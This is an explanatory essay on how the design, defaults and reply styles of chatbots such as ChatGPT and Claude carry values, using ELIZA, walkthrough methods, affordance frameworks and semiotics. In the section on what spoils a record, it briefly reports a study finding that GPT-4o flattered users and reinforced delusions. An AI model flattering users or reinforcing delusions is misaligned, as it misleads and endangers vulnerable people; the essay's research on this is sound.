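# How the design and default settings of AI chatbots carry values and shape what users do

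## What a chatbot interface is, and three claims made about it

A chatbot is a computer program that people use by exchanging messages with it in ordinary language. Chatbots date from around 1960, but they became the usual way people encounter artificial intelligence only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues report in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude together had billions of monthly users by late 2025.

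A chatbot's interface is everything through which a user interacts with the model, the trained system that produces the text. It includes the screen and its controls, the settings, and the form of the replies. Critics of chatbot design say that these things express values, that they change what people do, and that companies chose them for that purpose. Writers often make all three claims together, but one can be true of a design without the others, and each needs different evidence.

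### The screen, the settings and the replies

In 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT's screen consisted mainly of a box for typing a message and a much larger window where the reply appeared. *Interfacing Chat GPT*, by the writing scholar Desiree Dighton, lists what surrounded them: a history of past chats, a "new chat" button, user settings, and icons for sharing and for help. Four suggested requests, such as "Help me study" and "Plan an itinerary", appeared above the box. In 2024, a faint warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes appeared below it. The designers had left out the toolbars, drop-down menus and "submit" button found in most software, and the exchange ran down the page in a single column.

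Chatbot screens change fast, so any description of one needs a date. In November 2026, *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience* (Mangalam, 2026) reported a plan to merge ChatGPT's separate tabs for conversation and longer tasks. Later that month, *Mobilní aplikaci ChatGPT čeká výrazná změna designu* (Sobotka, 2026) described a navigation bar at the bottom of the phone screen and a way to pin favourite features. By December, according to *How to access the redesigned ChatGPT app* (Washenko, 2026), some users could switch on a new look built around personal AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their owner.

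The settings hold choices that persist from one chat to the next: which model answers, whether the service remembers earlier conversations, what the company may do with the text, and which "personality" the replies have. They are usually a few taps away from the conversation. To stop OpenAI from training on their chats, the users Dighton describes had to open the settings, find the data controls and turn off an option labelled "improve the model for everyone". Turning it off did not stop the company from collecting the chats.

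A chatbot's interface also includes the language of its replies, which serves many of the functions that menus and buttons serve in other software. *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment* (2025) notes that ChatGPT ran on the phones and laptops people already had, and that its novelty was an "active User Interface", one that takes part in a conversation.

The form of those replies comes largely from training. Engineers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which teaches it many styles. They then train it on sample conversations and on people's ratings of competing replies, which makes the kind of reply raters prefer more likely. The rating step is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters prefer headings or a warm tone, the model comes to use them more, whether or not anyone set that as a goal. The company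 also adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before the user's first message and that the user does not normally see. A system prompt can set a tone, rule out a topic or specify short answers, so the same model can be curt in one app and chatty in another.

Model behaviour is therefore part of the interface, which makes the interface harder to document. One screenshot is enough to document a button, but a model's habit of replying in a certain way is a matter of frequency, which can change with the question, the user's history or an overnight change to the system prompt.

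### Five terms

A *default* is what a user gets without choosing anything. The setting "Improve the model for everyone" is a default because it stays on until the user finds it and turns it off.

*Output style* means the length, layout, tone, hedging, openings and endings that recur across a chatbot's replies. For example, regularly answering yes-or-no questions with a compliment and three headed sections is an output style, though doing so once may not be.

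An *affordance* is what a feature makes easy, hard or impossible for a particular user to do. For example, Dighton notes that people could delete a chat but could not edit a reply inside the window. The same product can have different affordances for different users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) for August, Plus and Pro subscribers could have ChatGPT act whenever a new Gmail message arrived. People on the free plan could not, and got three scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day.

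A *value* is something people consider good or worth pursuing. Giving users a nearly empty screen with one box prioritizes an easy start over control of how the system works.

*Ideology* is a set of assumptions about how society is or should be that passes as common sense and favours some interests. The label on the data switch may be a small example. It presents handing over one's conversations as a contribution to "everyone", leaves out the company that gains from them, and makes turning the option off look slightly selfish. This interpretation is open to dispute, since better models do benefit many of the people who use them.

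### The desktop and the therapist

The idea that interfaces are not neutral is much older than ChatGPT. In writing studies, its usual starting point is "The Politics of the Interface", a 1994 article by Cynthia and Richard Selfe for teachers who were bringing computers into their classrooms. Selfe and Selfe called the interface "an interested and partial map of our culture", meaning that it reflected its maker's point of view and left things out. They argued that the desktop on the screens of the time, with its documents and folders, depicted corporate office life and reinforced the values of white middle- and upper-class users. *From GUI to NUI*, an essay on Microsoft's Kinect sensor, summarises their other arguments, that the software's hierarchical logic matched one Western way of ordering knowledge and that computers did not necessarily serve democratic ends. Selfe and Selfe urged teachers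 to build their own software and students to sketch the interfaces they would prefer. *About This Gallery* later took up that call by redesigning six familiar interfaces.

The on-screen office also has a plainer explanation. It came from the Xerox Star workstation. *The Xerox Star, a Retrospective* (Johnson, 1989) recounts that the Star's makers designed it as an office automation system for business professionals who produced memos and reports. People who work in an office can easily learn an interface that looks like one. This doesn't refute Selfe and Selfe, because the office imagery suited the first users' work and stayed when the machines moved into schools, where some pupils had to learn about offices as well as computers. Sherry Turkle, in *Life On The Screen*, likewise held that the Macintosh's simulated desktop was "far more than a user friendly gimmick" and introduced a way of thinking.

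ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, is the founding case for chatbots. *Interview Studies and Talking Interfaces* (Roach, 2026) describes an earlier conversational program, made in 1959 by Edmund Berkeley and colleagues in Toronto, that used 319 keywords to make small talk about the weather. ELIZA matters more here because Weizenbaum recorded how people treated it.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) sets out the program's simple mechanism in full. The program scanned a typed sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence up with a template attached to that word, and built a reply from the pieces. "I am" followed by any words could become "How long have you been" followed by the same words. When the program found no keyword, it often used a stock phrase, such as "please go on" or "tell me more" (Smithsonian Magazine). The best-known set of rules, called DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian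 psychotherapist, who mostly repeats patients' own words back to them. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats", the patient supplies the understanding by assuming that the question has a purpose.

In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum added a story about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he was writing that short exposures to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

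The story is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. It concerns one person, and wanting privacy is not a delusion, since people also want to be alone with a diary. Weizenbaum had users pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, and he reported that the replies deteriorated quickly when they dropped the role, so the instructions may explain part of the effect. The famous sample dialogue, often wrongly credited to the secretary, also has a complicated history. Berry and Ciston (2024) found earlier versions with different lines in the archives and concluded that someone had tidied up the published text. ELIZA is a first sign that a conversational form changes how people treat a program, but it doesn't show how much.

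### Value, effect and intent

A *value claim* holds that a design expresses or presupposes a value. The evidence for it comes from the design and should include a dated record of the feature, an argument connecting the feature to the value, and preferably a comparison with something else the designers could have done. Two scripts that Weizenbaum wrote for ELIZA allow such a comparison. DOCTOR concealed the program's misunderstandings, which he came to think was a bad general policy, so for a new version of ELIZA he wrote a script that exposed them. A user who wanted the area of a ball, for example, first had to tell the program whether a ball was a circle or a sphere. A reader can see from the scripts, without interviewing users, that DOCTOR favours smoothness and the later script favours candour.

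An *effect claim* holds that the design changes what users do or believe. Establishing it requires comparing people who encountered the feature with similar people who did not, ideally assigned at random. Close reading of the design cannot establish it, and neither can observing enthusiastic users of one chatbot, because they may have been different to begin with.

An *intent claim* holds that the maker chose the design in order to have the effect. The evidence for it has to come from the maker, through design documents, internal messages, testimony or public statements. In ELIZA's case, Weizenbaum wrote that one of DOCTOR's main aims was "to keep the conversation going", even if the program had to hide its misunderstandings to do it. This shows that he intended to prolong the exchange, but not that he intended users' emotional involvement, which he said startled him. *ELIZA Reinterpreted*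 (2024) argues that he never meant the program as a chatbot. *The Limits of Computation* observes that OpenAI has not fully explained why it settled on a chat format, and suggests that the developers were probably drawn by the ability to create personas. That may be right, but it is a guess based on the finished product.

Some words combine more than one claim. Filip (2025), introducing a paper on ChatGPT by Ben Grosser and Søren Bro Pold, writes about how language-based interfaces "manipulate users". "Manipulate" means that the interfaces affect users, and it at least suggests that the effect is intended.

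Chatbots commonly end a reply by offering more help. For example, when a user asks how long to boil an egg, the chatbot gives the time and then offers to suggest breakfast recipes. The three claims are about how to interpret this feature, rather than how often it occurs, which can be established by counting.

The offer clearly presents the chatbot as a willing helper and treats more conversation as welcome. Ghosh and colleagues take the value claim further, arguing that ending a reply with a choice of next steps makes the exchange look cooperative and obscures the possibility of contesting the answer. The chatbot invites the person boiling eggs to move on to recipes rather than ask whether six minutes was right. Someone else could see the offer as ordinary politeness, like a waiter's. Both readings fit the words. Choosing between them would require examining more replies, including some where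 the answer was doubtful and it would have been natural to end by inviting the user to check it.

Whether the offer changes what users do is a separate question. It might lead them to send more messages or check fewer answers, or they might stop noticing it within a week. A researcher could find out by showing some users the reply with the offer and others the same reply without it.

The closing offer by itself is weak evidence of the company's intent. The company may have wanted longer sessions, or it may have wanted to help people who don't know what to ask next. The offers may also have arisen without anyone deciding on them, because raters liked such endings during training. Even a system prompt that called for closing offers would show only that the company chose the feature, not why. A memo that measured the offers' success by the number of extra messages they brought in would be much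 stronger evidence that the company wanted longer sessions.

### The case that design is mostly functional

Many designers would say that critics read too much into ordinary choices, and ELIZA provides an example that supports them. Its users could not type a question mark because MIT's time-sharing system treated it as a command to delete the line. A critic who didn't know this might think the restriction was meant to cast the user as a patient who may only answer the therapist's questions.

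Usability, cost and habit explain much of what is on a chat screen. Dighton reports a 2023 evaluation in which Athul Anil checked ChatGPT against standard usability principles, found one minor problem, and recommended removing even more from the screen. Limits on free accounts presumably save money. Anyone who has used a phone expects a column of messages. Giving his program the role of a therapist also saved Weizenbaum work, because he didn't have to store facts about the world.

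Users also adapt products to their own purposes. The French theorist Michel de Certeau argued that people do this constantly, making "innumerable and infinitesimal transformations" to suit their own interests. Sano-Franchini (2026), in *What's “Critical” about “Critical AI”?*, applies this to chatbots: ordinary users already question the output and find tactics to make the chatbot work for them. They can ignore the closing offer or tell the chatbot to stop making it. Because users already do this, Sano-Franchini wants critics to ask what users seldom ask, such as who benefits from an interface and whom it leaves out.

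The functional argument is strongest against claims about intent because it offers another motive for the same design, though a company can have both motives. It is much weaker against claims about values. Dighton responded to the usability verdict by asking what and whom the design was nearly flawless for. The question is fair, because removing controls to make a screen easier to start using still puts ease ahead of control. De Certeau's point applies to claims about effects. It implies that many users will not be swayed by a feature, which is sometimes true, but how far users can adapt depends on what the interface lets them do and notice. They can usually get shorter replies by asking, but they can't choose to switch off a default they don't know exists.

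## Recording the interface and what its controls invite

Claims about value, effect and intent all rest on a description of the design, and readers need to be able to check that description after the product has changed. Researchers who study phone apps usually describe the design with a walkthrough, a step-by-step record of an app's screens and flows. Most follow the procedure in *The walkthrough method* (2018), which Light, Burgess and Duguay developed while studying dating apps and refined in workshops with more than 250 academics and graduate students.

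### Walking through an app

The work begins away from the screen, with what Light and colleagues call the environment of expected use. The researcher collects documents that reveal three things about the company's plans:

- The *vision* is the app's purpose and intended users. It appears in app-store descriptions, company blogs and press releases.
- The *operating model* is how the app brings in money or other benefits. Price lists, job advertisements and financial filings give clues to it.
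- *Governance* is the set of rules for users. Some are in the terms of service, and others are in the software, such as a filter that blocks posts on certain topics.

For a chatbot, this means saving dated copies of the pricing page, privacy policy, usage rules, and anything the company has published about how the model should behave.

The researcher then goes through the app as a user would, from signing up through everyday use to leaving, while taking screenshots, recording the screen and writing field notes. On each screen, Light and colleagues look at the arrangement of buttons and menus, the features that permit or require an action, the wording, and the associations of colours, fonts and pictures. In one of their examples, the period-tracking app Clue marked protected sex with a picture of a man's tie. The researcher records the tie as an observation and uses a separate column of the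 notes for the interpretation that it suggests a man who uses protection is a proper gentleman.

Researchers easily skip the last stage, in which the user leaves the app. When Light and colleagues wrote, deleting the Facebook app from an iPhone removed data from the phone but not from Facebook's database. To remove it from the database, users had to log in to the website, where Facebook told them that friends would miss them, showed them pictures of those friends and offered them seven days to change their minds. A researcher who recorded only everyday use would have missed this process.

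Software engineers also use walkthroughs to find out whether people use a product as its designers planned. Light and colleagues look instead for "material traces" of the designers' intentions. They accept that some features may be by-products of programming and suggest checking interviews with developers.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) made the method easier to repeat in *Playing Games with My Heart*, a study of companion apps, which offer simulated friends and partners. They recorded Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi on factory-reset phones of the same model, using new accounts. In each round, a single researcher followed a fixed script. The first round covered creating an account and a character, and the second covered everything available without paying, including all the settings. In the third, the researcher bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid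 features and cancelled. The team also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, then reopened it and sent a message. These breaks let the team record attempts to bring a user back, which they would miss in a single session.

For the second and third rounds, two people separately marked each app's recordings against a list of questions, then met to compare their marks. Part of the list covered dark patterns (designs that work against the user's interests) that rely on misleading, hidden or delayed information. The team counted 87 of these across the five apps and disagreed about four. Because the pairs had talked before the final count, the low number of disagreements shows that two people could agree on a common record, but not how often people would mark the same things without conferring.

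### When the replies have no end

A researcher can try every button in a dating app but can't read every reply a chatbot might produce, and the same prompt often gets a different reply the second time. In *Walkthrough of Anthropomorphic Features in AI Assistant Tools*, Maeda (2025) therefore used planned prompts to sample replies from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and looked for anthropomorphic features, those that make a machine seem human.

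Maeda used interview prompts instead of research into expected use, asking each chatbot the same questions. These included what its limitations were, why it called itself "I", whether it had free will and what responsibilities it had towards users and its makers.

Maeda's study used role-play prompts in place of everyday use. To choose the tasks, Maeda asked the chatbots what people commonly used them for, repeated the question ten times, and sorted the answers into help with projects, consultation and social interaction. Each task had a plain version, a version that gave the chatbot a role (such as best friend), and a version that added an emotional cue. Maeda entered each of the about 100 prompts in a separate chat so that earlier exchanges could not influence the reply, then marked language in the replies that implied thought, intention, bodily or emotional states, or a relationship with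 the user.

All four chatbots denied having emotions but also used emotional language. One Copilot reply disclaimed feelings and called its role "quite fulfilling" in the same sentence. All four used "I" and ended their replies with invitations to continue. Copilot's tone was the friendliest, with emojis, and Claude's was more formal. "What is your purpose?" drew more human-like language than "What is the purpose of ChatGPT?", and roles and emotional cues drew even more. When the user claimed to be tired and to need comfort, the replies became sympathetic and encouraging.

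These results show a range of behaviour, but not how common any of it is. Maeda gives examples instead of rates, so a reader can't tell whether Copilot expressed excitement in a tenth of its replies or in nearly all of them. Some of the coding is also debatable. For example, Maeda counted "I'm confident" as a biological metaphor, though the phrase can simply express a degree of certainty. The plain prompts are the relevant ones for judging the chatbot's ordinary output style, because a friendly reply to someone who has asked for a friend is weak evidence of it.

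A chatbot's interview answers about its own purpose come from its training and system prompt. They are good evidence of how the chatbot presents itself, but they may not match the company's plans, so they are poor evidence of the maker's vision. Similarly, a chatbot's list of common tasks is a weak substitute for logs of what people ask.

Maeda also didn't cover signing up or leaving, and didn't give the model versions or the dates of the chats. Anyone who repeats the prompts today will be testing different models, and won't know whether a new result contradicts the old one or reflects an update. A fuller record would combine the two methods, using a conventional walkthrough to record the screen and settings and a fixed set of prompts to record the replies. The researcher should run each prompt several times and keep the full text of every reply.

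### What a control makes easy or hard

After recording the interface, researchers can work out what each control invites people to do. In 2015, the media scholar Mel Stanfill proposed a way to do this for websites. As Dighton explains it, Stanfill divided affordances into three kinds. *Functional* affordances are things people can operate, such as menus and text boxes. *Cognitive* affordances are messages about what users can and should do. *Sensory* affordances are visual and tactile features that attract attention, give pleasure or build a brand.

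Pratt Institute's *Design Critique* of Claude's phone app, a student piece from February 2026, describes a home screen with all three. The text box is functional, the grey words "Chat with Claude" inside it are cognitive, and the orange star above it is sensory. The categories help because the three can suggest different uses. The box accepts a ten-page contract, but the word "chat" suggests something shorter and more sociable.

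Stanfill was mainly interested in how a design makes some uses seem normal and others odd. *Data and Algorithms in Transition*, which builds on this approach, adds that leaving a feature out can convey a norm just as including one can.

A list of affordances can still be too coarse. An essay on the sociology site The Society Pages objects that such lists usually cover only what a feature affords. Its example is the gender field that Facebook required users to fill in, a drop-down menu that offered less freedom than a blank box would but more than a choice between male and female. To describe the menu well, an analyst has to explain how strongly it pushes people and which people it pushes.

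The sociologist Jenny Davis developed the *mechanisms and conditions* framework for this purpose. It uses six verbs, which are shorthand for the results of a design and don't imply that a button wants anything:

| Verb | Meaning | Example in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks for an action that users can decline | A pop-up asking which of two replies is better, with a way to skip it |
| Demand | Makes an action compulsory | A terms-of-use screen that users must accept |
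| Encourage | Makes an action easy or attractive | A suggested prompt that needs one tap |
| Discourage | Leaves an action possible but awkward | A switch several menus deep |
| Refuse | Makes an action impossible | A reply that users cannot edit |
| Allow | Leaves an action open without pushing it | A text box that accepts any topic |

The verb can change between users, depending on three conditions. *Perception* is whether a person notices and understands the option. *Dexterity* is whether they can carry it out. *Cultural and institutional legitimacy* concerns their social position. For example, an employee on a company account may know how to turn on a private mode but still feel unable to do it.

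### The feedback buttons in ChatGPT

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) applies Davis's framework to the controls people use to rate ChatGPT's replies. In May 2023, users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and then add a comment. Checkboxes in the comment window reflected a common formula for model behaviour, "helpful, honest, and harmless". Users who had asked for a second version of a reply could also mark it as better, worse or the same. Companies can use these ratings in training. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI used feedback about false statements to make GPT-4 less prone to them than its predecessor.

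They concluded that the interface requests feedback in that formula's terms and demands that people use ChatGPT before they can comment. This requirement excludes people who have never opened ChatGPT but are wrongly described in its answers. The interface encourages quick ratings and comments about performance. It discourages group feedback and discussion between users, refuses changes to a rating after submission, and allows people to complain elsewhere, such as on Reddit.

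Some of these labels are debatable. For example, if users can't read or co-sign each other's comments in the feedback window, "refuses" may describe its treatment of group feedback better than "discourages". Analysts can agree on what the buttons do and still choose different verbs, so a record should describe the behaviour before classifying it.

Cooper and Zafiroglu also surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, recruited through social media, technical forums and Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. They found that 76% of respondents had used the thumbs buttons, 63% had rated a regenerated reply and 29% had written a comment. Nearly everyone who had used these features found them easy to use. Among 78 respondents who had not used them, the most common reason was not knowing about them (35%). In Davis's terms, this is a matter of perception, because a button can't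 encourage feedback from someone who hasn't noticed it. People who had used other AI tools before ChatGPT were somewhat more likely to write comments.

The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, give feedback about their own uses, report faults or suggest features. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Only 11% of the commenters had received any follow-up from OpenAI.

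These percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users in general. The Prolific volunteers first answered screening questions about whether they gave feedback, more than three quarters of all respondents were under 35, and everyone reported their behaviour from memory. But anyone can confirm from the controls, without relying on the survey, that the buttons favour quick individual ratings over collective input.

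Cooper and Zafiroglu also suggest that the design itself leads users to concentrate on performance. The survey could not establish this because it had no comparison group with a different form. People may simply care most about whether an answer is right. A fair test would give some users a form that asked about social harms and see whether their comments changed. The buttons are also poor evidence that OpenAI wanted to avoid comments about social harms, since its launch announcement had asked for reports of harmful outputs.

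Their screenshots are a good model because each is labelled with a month and year. Readers can see that a thumbs-down opened an empty comment box in 2023 but a list of categories by May 2024. The survey answers concern the earlier design.

### A model inventory

An inventory condenses the record to one row per element, with the same three facts in each row. The first four rows below use details from the Pratt Institute critique, and the last uses details from Cooper and Zafiroglu.

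| Element | State on first use | Steps to change it | Alternative not offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting (Claude phone app, February 2026) | "How can I help you this evening"; varies with the time of day | Not recorded | A notice of what the model does badly |
| Model selector (same screen) | "Sonnet 4.5" on the critic's phone; check on a new account | Tap the name and choose another | Labels describing what each model is good for |
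| "+" button (same screen) | Closed | One tap shows uploads, reply styles and switches for web search, research and health | A separate labelled icon for each function |
| Incognito icon (same screen) | Apparently off; check on a new account | One tap, which also brings up an explanation | Incognito as the starting state |
| Rating buttons (ChatGPT website, May 2024) | No rating | One click; a thumbs-down then brings up categories; no changes after submission | A joint rating, or discussion with other users |

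"Not recorded" is a valid entry, because a blank cell could mean either that users cannot change the greeting or that nobody checked whether they can.

The final column gives the analyst the most freedom, because an analyst can always imagine a better design. The most convincing alternatives already exist in a rival product, an earlier version or a different subscription. For example, *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (Kereopa-Yorke, 2025), which compares the screens of several chatbots, describes an earlier version of ChatGPT that listed the model's weaknesses in a prominent column headed "Limitations". This shows that a company could put such a notice on a chat screen, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI later gave its warnings less space.

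An inventory should also identify which company's software each element belongs to. The Pratt Institute critique praises the "carefully chosen" word suggestions above the keyboard, "I" and "I'm", as part of Claude's design, and complains that the screen has two microphone icons. The suggestions and one of the microphones almost certainly came from the phone's own keyboard. Opening the keyboard in another app on the same phone would have shown whether they did.

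Another common mistake is to record an inference as an observation. Kereopa-Yorke watched replies appear gradually, as if someone were typing them, and concluded that each reply was complete before the animation began. A screen recording can't establish this, because it shows when words reach the screen, not when the server produced them. Language models generate text one piece at a time, and chat services commonly send the pieces as they arrive, so the model may still have been generating each reply as it appeared. A researcher would need to log the data passing between the app and the server to find out.

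### What spoils a record

The date is the most damaging detail to leave out of the notes, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responded to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. Some of the tests used the API, which lets programmers send requests to a model without the chat screen. In API tests of the same model name two months apart, the behaviour completely reversed. A name like "ChatGPT" or even "GPT-4o" is therefore not enough to identify what someone examined. The notes should give the date and time, the app version, the device and the model name on the screen, and the researcher should keep the original screenshots and recordings.

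Kirgis and colleagues also found that testing through the API was a poor substitute for testing in the chat interface. With GPT-4o, behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions were nearly twice as intense through the API, and the chat version referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and reversed, so researchers can't correct API results with a simple adjustment.

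Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested more ordinary questions by sending identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the available settings did not reliably remove the difference. Anyone making a claim about what users see should collect replies from the product those users have.

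Their precautions also deal with several problems with walkthroughs. They created new accounts and kept each provider's accounts on one subscription plan, because free and paid users may get different models and features. They turned off memory and chat history, started every question in a new chat and carried no browser data from one trial to the next. For each question, they submitted the prompts by both routes within seconds, so an update was unlikely to fall between them, and they ran everything five times.

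A clean account shows what a newcomer gets, but someone with two years of saved conversations may receive quite different replies. Even the greeting can depend on the account, as in one Gemini screen in Kereopa-Yorke's comparison that reads "Hello, Lisa". Light and colleagues suggest making several profiles when an app adapts to its users. For a chatbot, researchers could create one new profile and another with a documented history, then report the differences between them as findings.

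A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions to different users and compares the results, usually without telling them, are harder to deal with. Wang and colleagues kept the network and the plan constant and still could not rule such tests out. Researchers can guard against this problem by having several people record the same screen on the same day, from separate accounts, and publishing any differences between the recordings. A difference might come from a test or from a gradual release, like that of the redesigned ChatGPT app in December 2026, but either way a single screenshot would have misrepresented what everyone saw.

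Language and country settings also affect the record. Rauh and colleagues searched for apps in the Irish and British versions of Google's app store, and might have found different ones elsewhere. Translation can change the wording that a value claim depends on. An argument about "Improve the model for everyone" relies on the word "everyone", which may have no equivalent in the French or Japanese label. The researcher should note the country and the menu and prompt languages, and quote each label in the original beside any translation.

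## Reading the screen as a set of signs

After recording what is on a screen, an analyst still has to explain what it means. Semiotics, the study of signs, provides a vocabulary for this. A sign is anything that stands for something else to somebody, such as a word, a colour or a picture of a paper clip.

### Signs and modes

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose lectures were published in 1916, described a sign as having two parts. The *signifier* is the form, such as the sound of the word "heavy", and the *signified* is the concept, in this case heaviness. Saussure called the link between them arbitrary. Nothing in the sound suggests weight, and other languages use different sounds. English speakers understand the word because they have learned the same convention and because the word contrasts with others, such as "light".

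The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided the sign into three parts, and *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen, 2025) applies this division to chatbots. The *representamen* is the form people perceive, the *object* is what it refers to, and the *interpretant* is its effect on whoever interprets it. Peirce also sorted signs by their connection to the object. An *icon* resembles its object, an *index* is factually connected to it (as smoke is to fire), and a *symbol* is connected to it by convention. One button can be more than one kind of sign. The paper clip in a chat window is an icon of a paper clip and, by convention, a symbol for attaching a file.

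Social semiotics focuses on the people who make signs and the circumstances they make them in. In *What modes can and cannot do*, Bezemer (2023) traces the theory of Gunther Kress, who co-founded the field, back to a drawing by Kress's four-year-old son. The boy drew seven circles and said the drawing was a car. Kress reasoned that the boy drew circles because they are like wheels, and wheels were what mattered to him about cars. He concluded that people choose forms that seem to them to fit what they want to express, and that the choice reflects their interests. Kress thought this contradicted Saussure, but Bezemer thinks it adds to Saussure's theory, because a person can pick a fitting word even though the word's sound is arbitrary.

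Kress used the word *mode* for a resource that a society has shaped for making meaning, such as writing, image, layout, colour or gesture. Each mode requires different decisions. Someone who writes "a plant cell has a nucleus" needs a verb to connect the cell and the nucleus but can leave the nucleus's position open. A drawing of the cell needs no verb, but the nucleus has to go somewhere, and viewers may take its position seriously. Similarly, a designer who adds a warning to a chat screen has to choose its place, size and colour as well as its words, and users can read meaning into all of them.

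### Three questions for any screen

Kress and Theo van Leeuwen turned this theory into a method for analysing pictures and layouts in their book *Reading Images* (1996). They adapted the linguist Michael Halliday's account of what language does, and their method comes down to three questions:

- What does the screen represent? The answer covers the people, things and actions it depicts or names, and those it leaves out.
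- What relation does it set up with the viewer? In a picture, this depends on gaze, distance and angle. A face looking straight out makes a kind of demand on the viewer, and a view from below gives the person in the picture more power. In writing, it depends on features such as commands, questions and the word "you".
- How does placement rank the parts? Size, contrast, frames and position make some elements more prominent than others.

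A sign's meaning depends on context. In *Multimodal literacy*, van Leeuwen emphasises that readers need to know the conventions of a particular setting as well as the general grammar of images. Black-and-white graphics, for example, were ordinary on an early Macintosh but look like a deliberate style on a phone today.

### Templates that favour some meanings

Van Leeuwen and his colleagues Emilia Djonov and Kay O'Halloran studied Microsoft PowerPoint as a *semiotic technology*, a technology for making meaning. Such software gives people layouts, fonts and animations, and limits how they can combine them. Its influence is easiest to see in templates. *Essential to Digital Literacy* points out that a template sets much of the genre in advance, and that a person who starts from one may not be able to escape that genre.

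The main precedent for analysing everyday software this way is Kvåle's work on Microsoft Word. *Software as ideology* (Kvåle, 2016) argues that Word and SmartArt, its set of ready-made diagrams, bring the values and styles of office management into education. A companion chapter, *Å kommunisere fagkunnskap digitalt* (Kvåle, 2016), follows this process from the software to the texts people made with it, and then to what they said about making them.

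To study the software, Kvåle used old manuals as well as the program itself. A guide to Word 6.0 taught readers to draw a hierarchy so that they could make an organisation chart. Later versions of Word had a command called "Insert organisation chart", and in Word 2010 the first of SmartArt's 13 hierarchy templates was still an organisation chart.

The texts were 16 assignments in which Norwegian student teachers had to draw grammar trees, which are diagrams that split a word or sentence into its parts. Textbooks draw these trees with plain lines. One student's SmartArt version put the pieces of *guttedoen* ("the boys' toilet") in shaded boxes with rounded corners. Kvåle describes the result as grammar made to look like a decorated organisation chart.

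Word made the office style much easier to produce than the textbook style, but only five of the 16 students used SmartArt. Four used Word's drawing tools, four used another program such as Paint, and three photographed trees they had drawn by hand. One student built her trees from 42 text boxes and 37 arrows, and complained about how long it took.

The manuals strongly support the claim that the template carries values, because they show where it came from. The evidence that it changes how people understand grammar is much weaker. Kvåle didn't compare these students with others who had a template for grammar trees, or ask readers whether the boxes made them think of an office. Microsoft's *All SmartArt graphics, described* also recommends a different template, Grouped List, for "hierarchical information" without mentioning organisations.

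A chat window is also a semiotic technology. Its single column makes it easy to ask one question after another but awkward to compare two answers side by side.

### A cartoon teenager and a professor who never nods

*A multimodal social semiotic rethinking of agency in AI-assisted designs* applies the method to Duolingo, a company that makes a language-learning app and an English test. The researchers looked at screenshots and tried demos and practice tests. They identified the modes on each screen, considered how these worked together and what effect they might have, and then inferred the principles behind the design.

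In one feature, learners practise speaking on a simulated video call with Lily, a bored-looking cartoon teenager with purple hair. She looks straight at the learner from eye level and a medium distance, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a personal relationship. As a cartoon, Lily has what social semioticians call low modality, meaning that she doesn't look much like a real human. According to the researchers, this may make the call feel safe because it doesn't resemble an exam, or it may be a sign that learners needn't take the call very seriously.

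The English test uses a cartoon professor. He sits slightly below the test-taker's eye level, which makes him seem less powerful. He blinks and raises his eyebrows while the person speaks, but he never nods, since a nod could look like approval of the answer. His eyes turn towards the "Continue" button when it is time to press it.

The researchers also point out that nothing on Lily's screen refers to the people who wrote the instructions behind her conversation. They call the AI's part in the conversation "devolved agency", meaning that it acts as a stand-in for those designers.

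The researchers support this careful description with Duolingo's own publications and clarifications from its staff. They interviewed no learners, though, so "safe" is their judgement of how the call might feel. Their contacts at the company helped them check how the features work, but a critic with no such ties might have asked more about what Duolingo gains from a friendly character.

### One chat screen, element by element

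Claude's screen in early 2026 is a convenient example because two records of it exist. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) records the start screens of Claude and ChatGPT as they appeared in January, and a Pratt Institute critique from February covers Claude's phone app.

The phone app opened with "How can I help you this evening" above a box for typing. The screen did not depict a machine, a company or the text that the model learned from. The greeting casts the program as a host or shop assistant and the user as a guest. The blank space around the greeting and box draws attention to them, and is also a recognisable corporate style. Ledin and Machin (2022), in *Semiotics of modernist space in the branding of organisations*, found it throughout the rebranding material of Örebro University in Sweden, where wide white borders isolated the words and photographs showed large,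 airy rooms. On a phone, blank space also leaves room for the reply.

The name "Claude" suggests a person because it is a human first name, but the logo, an orange star with no face, does not.

Chatbot text can appear as if someone were typing it, which So and colleagues interpret as a suggestion of speech. In Peirce's terms, the moving text is an icon of a person typing or talking because it resembles one. It can also be an index of the model at work, if the words appear as the model generates them. Finding out whether the display makes people trust the answer more requires experiments.

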